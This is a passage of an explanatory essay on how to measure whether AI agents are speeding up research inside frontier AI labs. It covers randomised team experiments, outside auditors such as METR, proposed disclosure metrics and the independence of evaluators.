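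A lab could fill that gap by combining a fixed target with random assignment. It would give 20 teams the same training method and the same number of chips, let a randomly chosen half use agents, and ask every team to improve the method for a month. If teams without agents cut the compute needed to reach the target by a factor of 1.2, and teams with agents cut it by a factor of 1.44, equal to two successive cuts of 1.2, then agents doubled the pace. Because every team has limited chips, the result would include the compute bottleneck that task experiments leave out. Of these designs, this one comes closest to measuring progress speedup.

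It would also take the most researcher time, 100 months with five people in each team, and it might still be too small. If the standard deviation of the log of teams' progress is 0.5, ten teams on each side give an 80% chance of detecting a speedup only if it is about 1.9-fold or more. Telling a twofold speedup from a 1.5-fold one would take about 48 teams on each side, or 40 years of researchers' time in total. A month's work on one training method also leaves out slower parts of research, such as deciding which line of work to start.

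### What could auditors add?

Outside auditors can check whether a lab has chosen its measures or its dates to suit itself. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took far less labour than a team experiment would. But even complete records cannot show what would have happened without AI. Auditors would learn more if they could also ask a lab to run an experiment and could publish the result whatever it was.

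They also need to be able to show their evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that METR's report "is missing too much" because Anthropic had redacted most of its evidence. Cotra, who thinks AI has greatly accelerated research, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she had already argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Similarly, an auditor cannot verify that the pace of research has doubled until the lab specifies what it is measuring and the baseline it is using.

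### Proposals for shared figures

In March 2025, METR recommended that the US government measure how far the leading AI developers had automated their research. A year later, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics, including randomised trials, staff surveys, headcount, and how researchers divide their time. The paper recommends using them together because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

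Records of researchers' time and labs' spending would narrow some disputes that now rest on guesses. Kwa's estimate of labour uplift depends heavily on the share of time that researchers used to spend on code, which time records would have supplied. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build software to track this time. They also want labs to track how much of their research spending goes to compute and other capital. Economists could use that to estimate the labour exponent, which determines how much research speeds up when staff work faster.

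In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes three measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, for the first, Anthropic searched Slack messages and other work records and rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable figures but concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

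Despite the title, none of the three measures the pace of research. Claude could lead a quarter of a lab's research whether AI had made the lab 1.2 times as fast or three times as fast. The think tank IFP likewise found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but a poorer understanding of how much that automation will accelerate capabilities.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) object in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that each lab chooses what to disclose, when, and by which metrics. They also argue that measures of how much work AI does are saturated or soon will be. When AI writes 90% of a lab's code, for instance, that share can barely rise, however much research speeds up. They want a US government standard that covers, among other things, how autonomously agents handle each type of task and how much compute agents can use on experiments without approval.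 These figures would be better evidence of who controls the research than of how fast it goes.

METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that humans lose control of frontier AI. The AI Futures Project proposes sharing much more than metrics. Its "Plan A", which Cotra (2026) discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is an agreement between the United States and China that would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher could see and run any experiment an AI researcher could run. Outsiders could then compare old and new training methods for themselves.

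### What have labs agreed to disclose?

Anthropic plans to publish its three measurements regularly and has given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company cannot block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. These terms are much better for readers than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything not already public. If the categories are as narrow as they sound, METR could publish a trend in algorithmic efficiency.

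OpenAI has promised to admit outside evaluators too, and it signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. But the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic will also pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they evaluate.

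A trusted intermediary can feasibly compare labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR private information, including trends in their pace of progress, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic withheld details of its speedup from METR's public report for both commercial and safety reasons, since the details could help other developers go faster. Both reasons apply more to how a lab sped up than to how much. An index of algorithmic efficiency, with 2024 set to 1, would show the pace without describing any method. It might still help rivals a little, since a sharp rise soon after a known change of direction would suggest that the change had worked.

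Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly for release as industry-wide totals. Releasing only totals would protect each lab's secrets but hide the differences between labs. If three labs had sped up by factors of 1.9, 1.3 and 1.2, the published average would be about 1.5, and outsiders could not tell that one lab had nearly doubled its pace.
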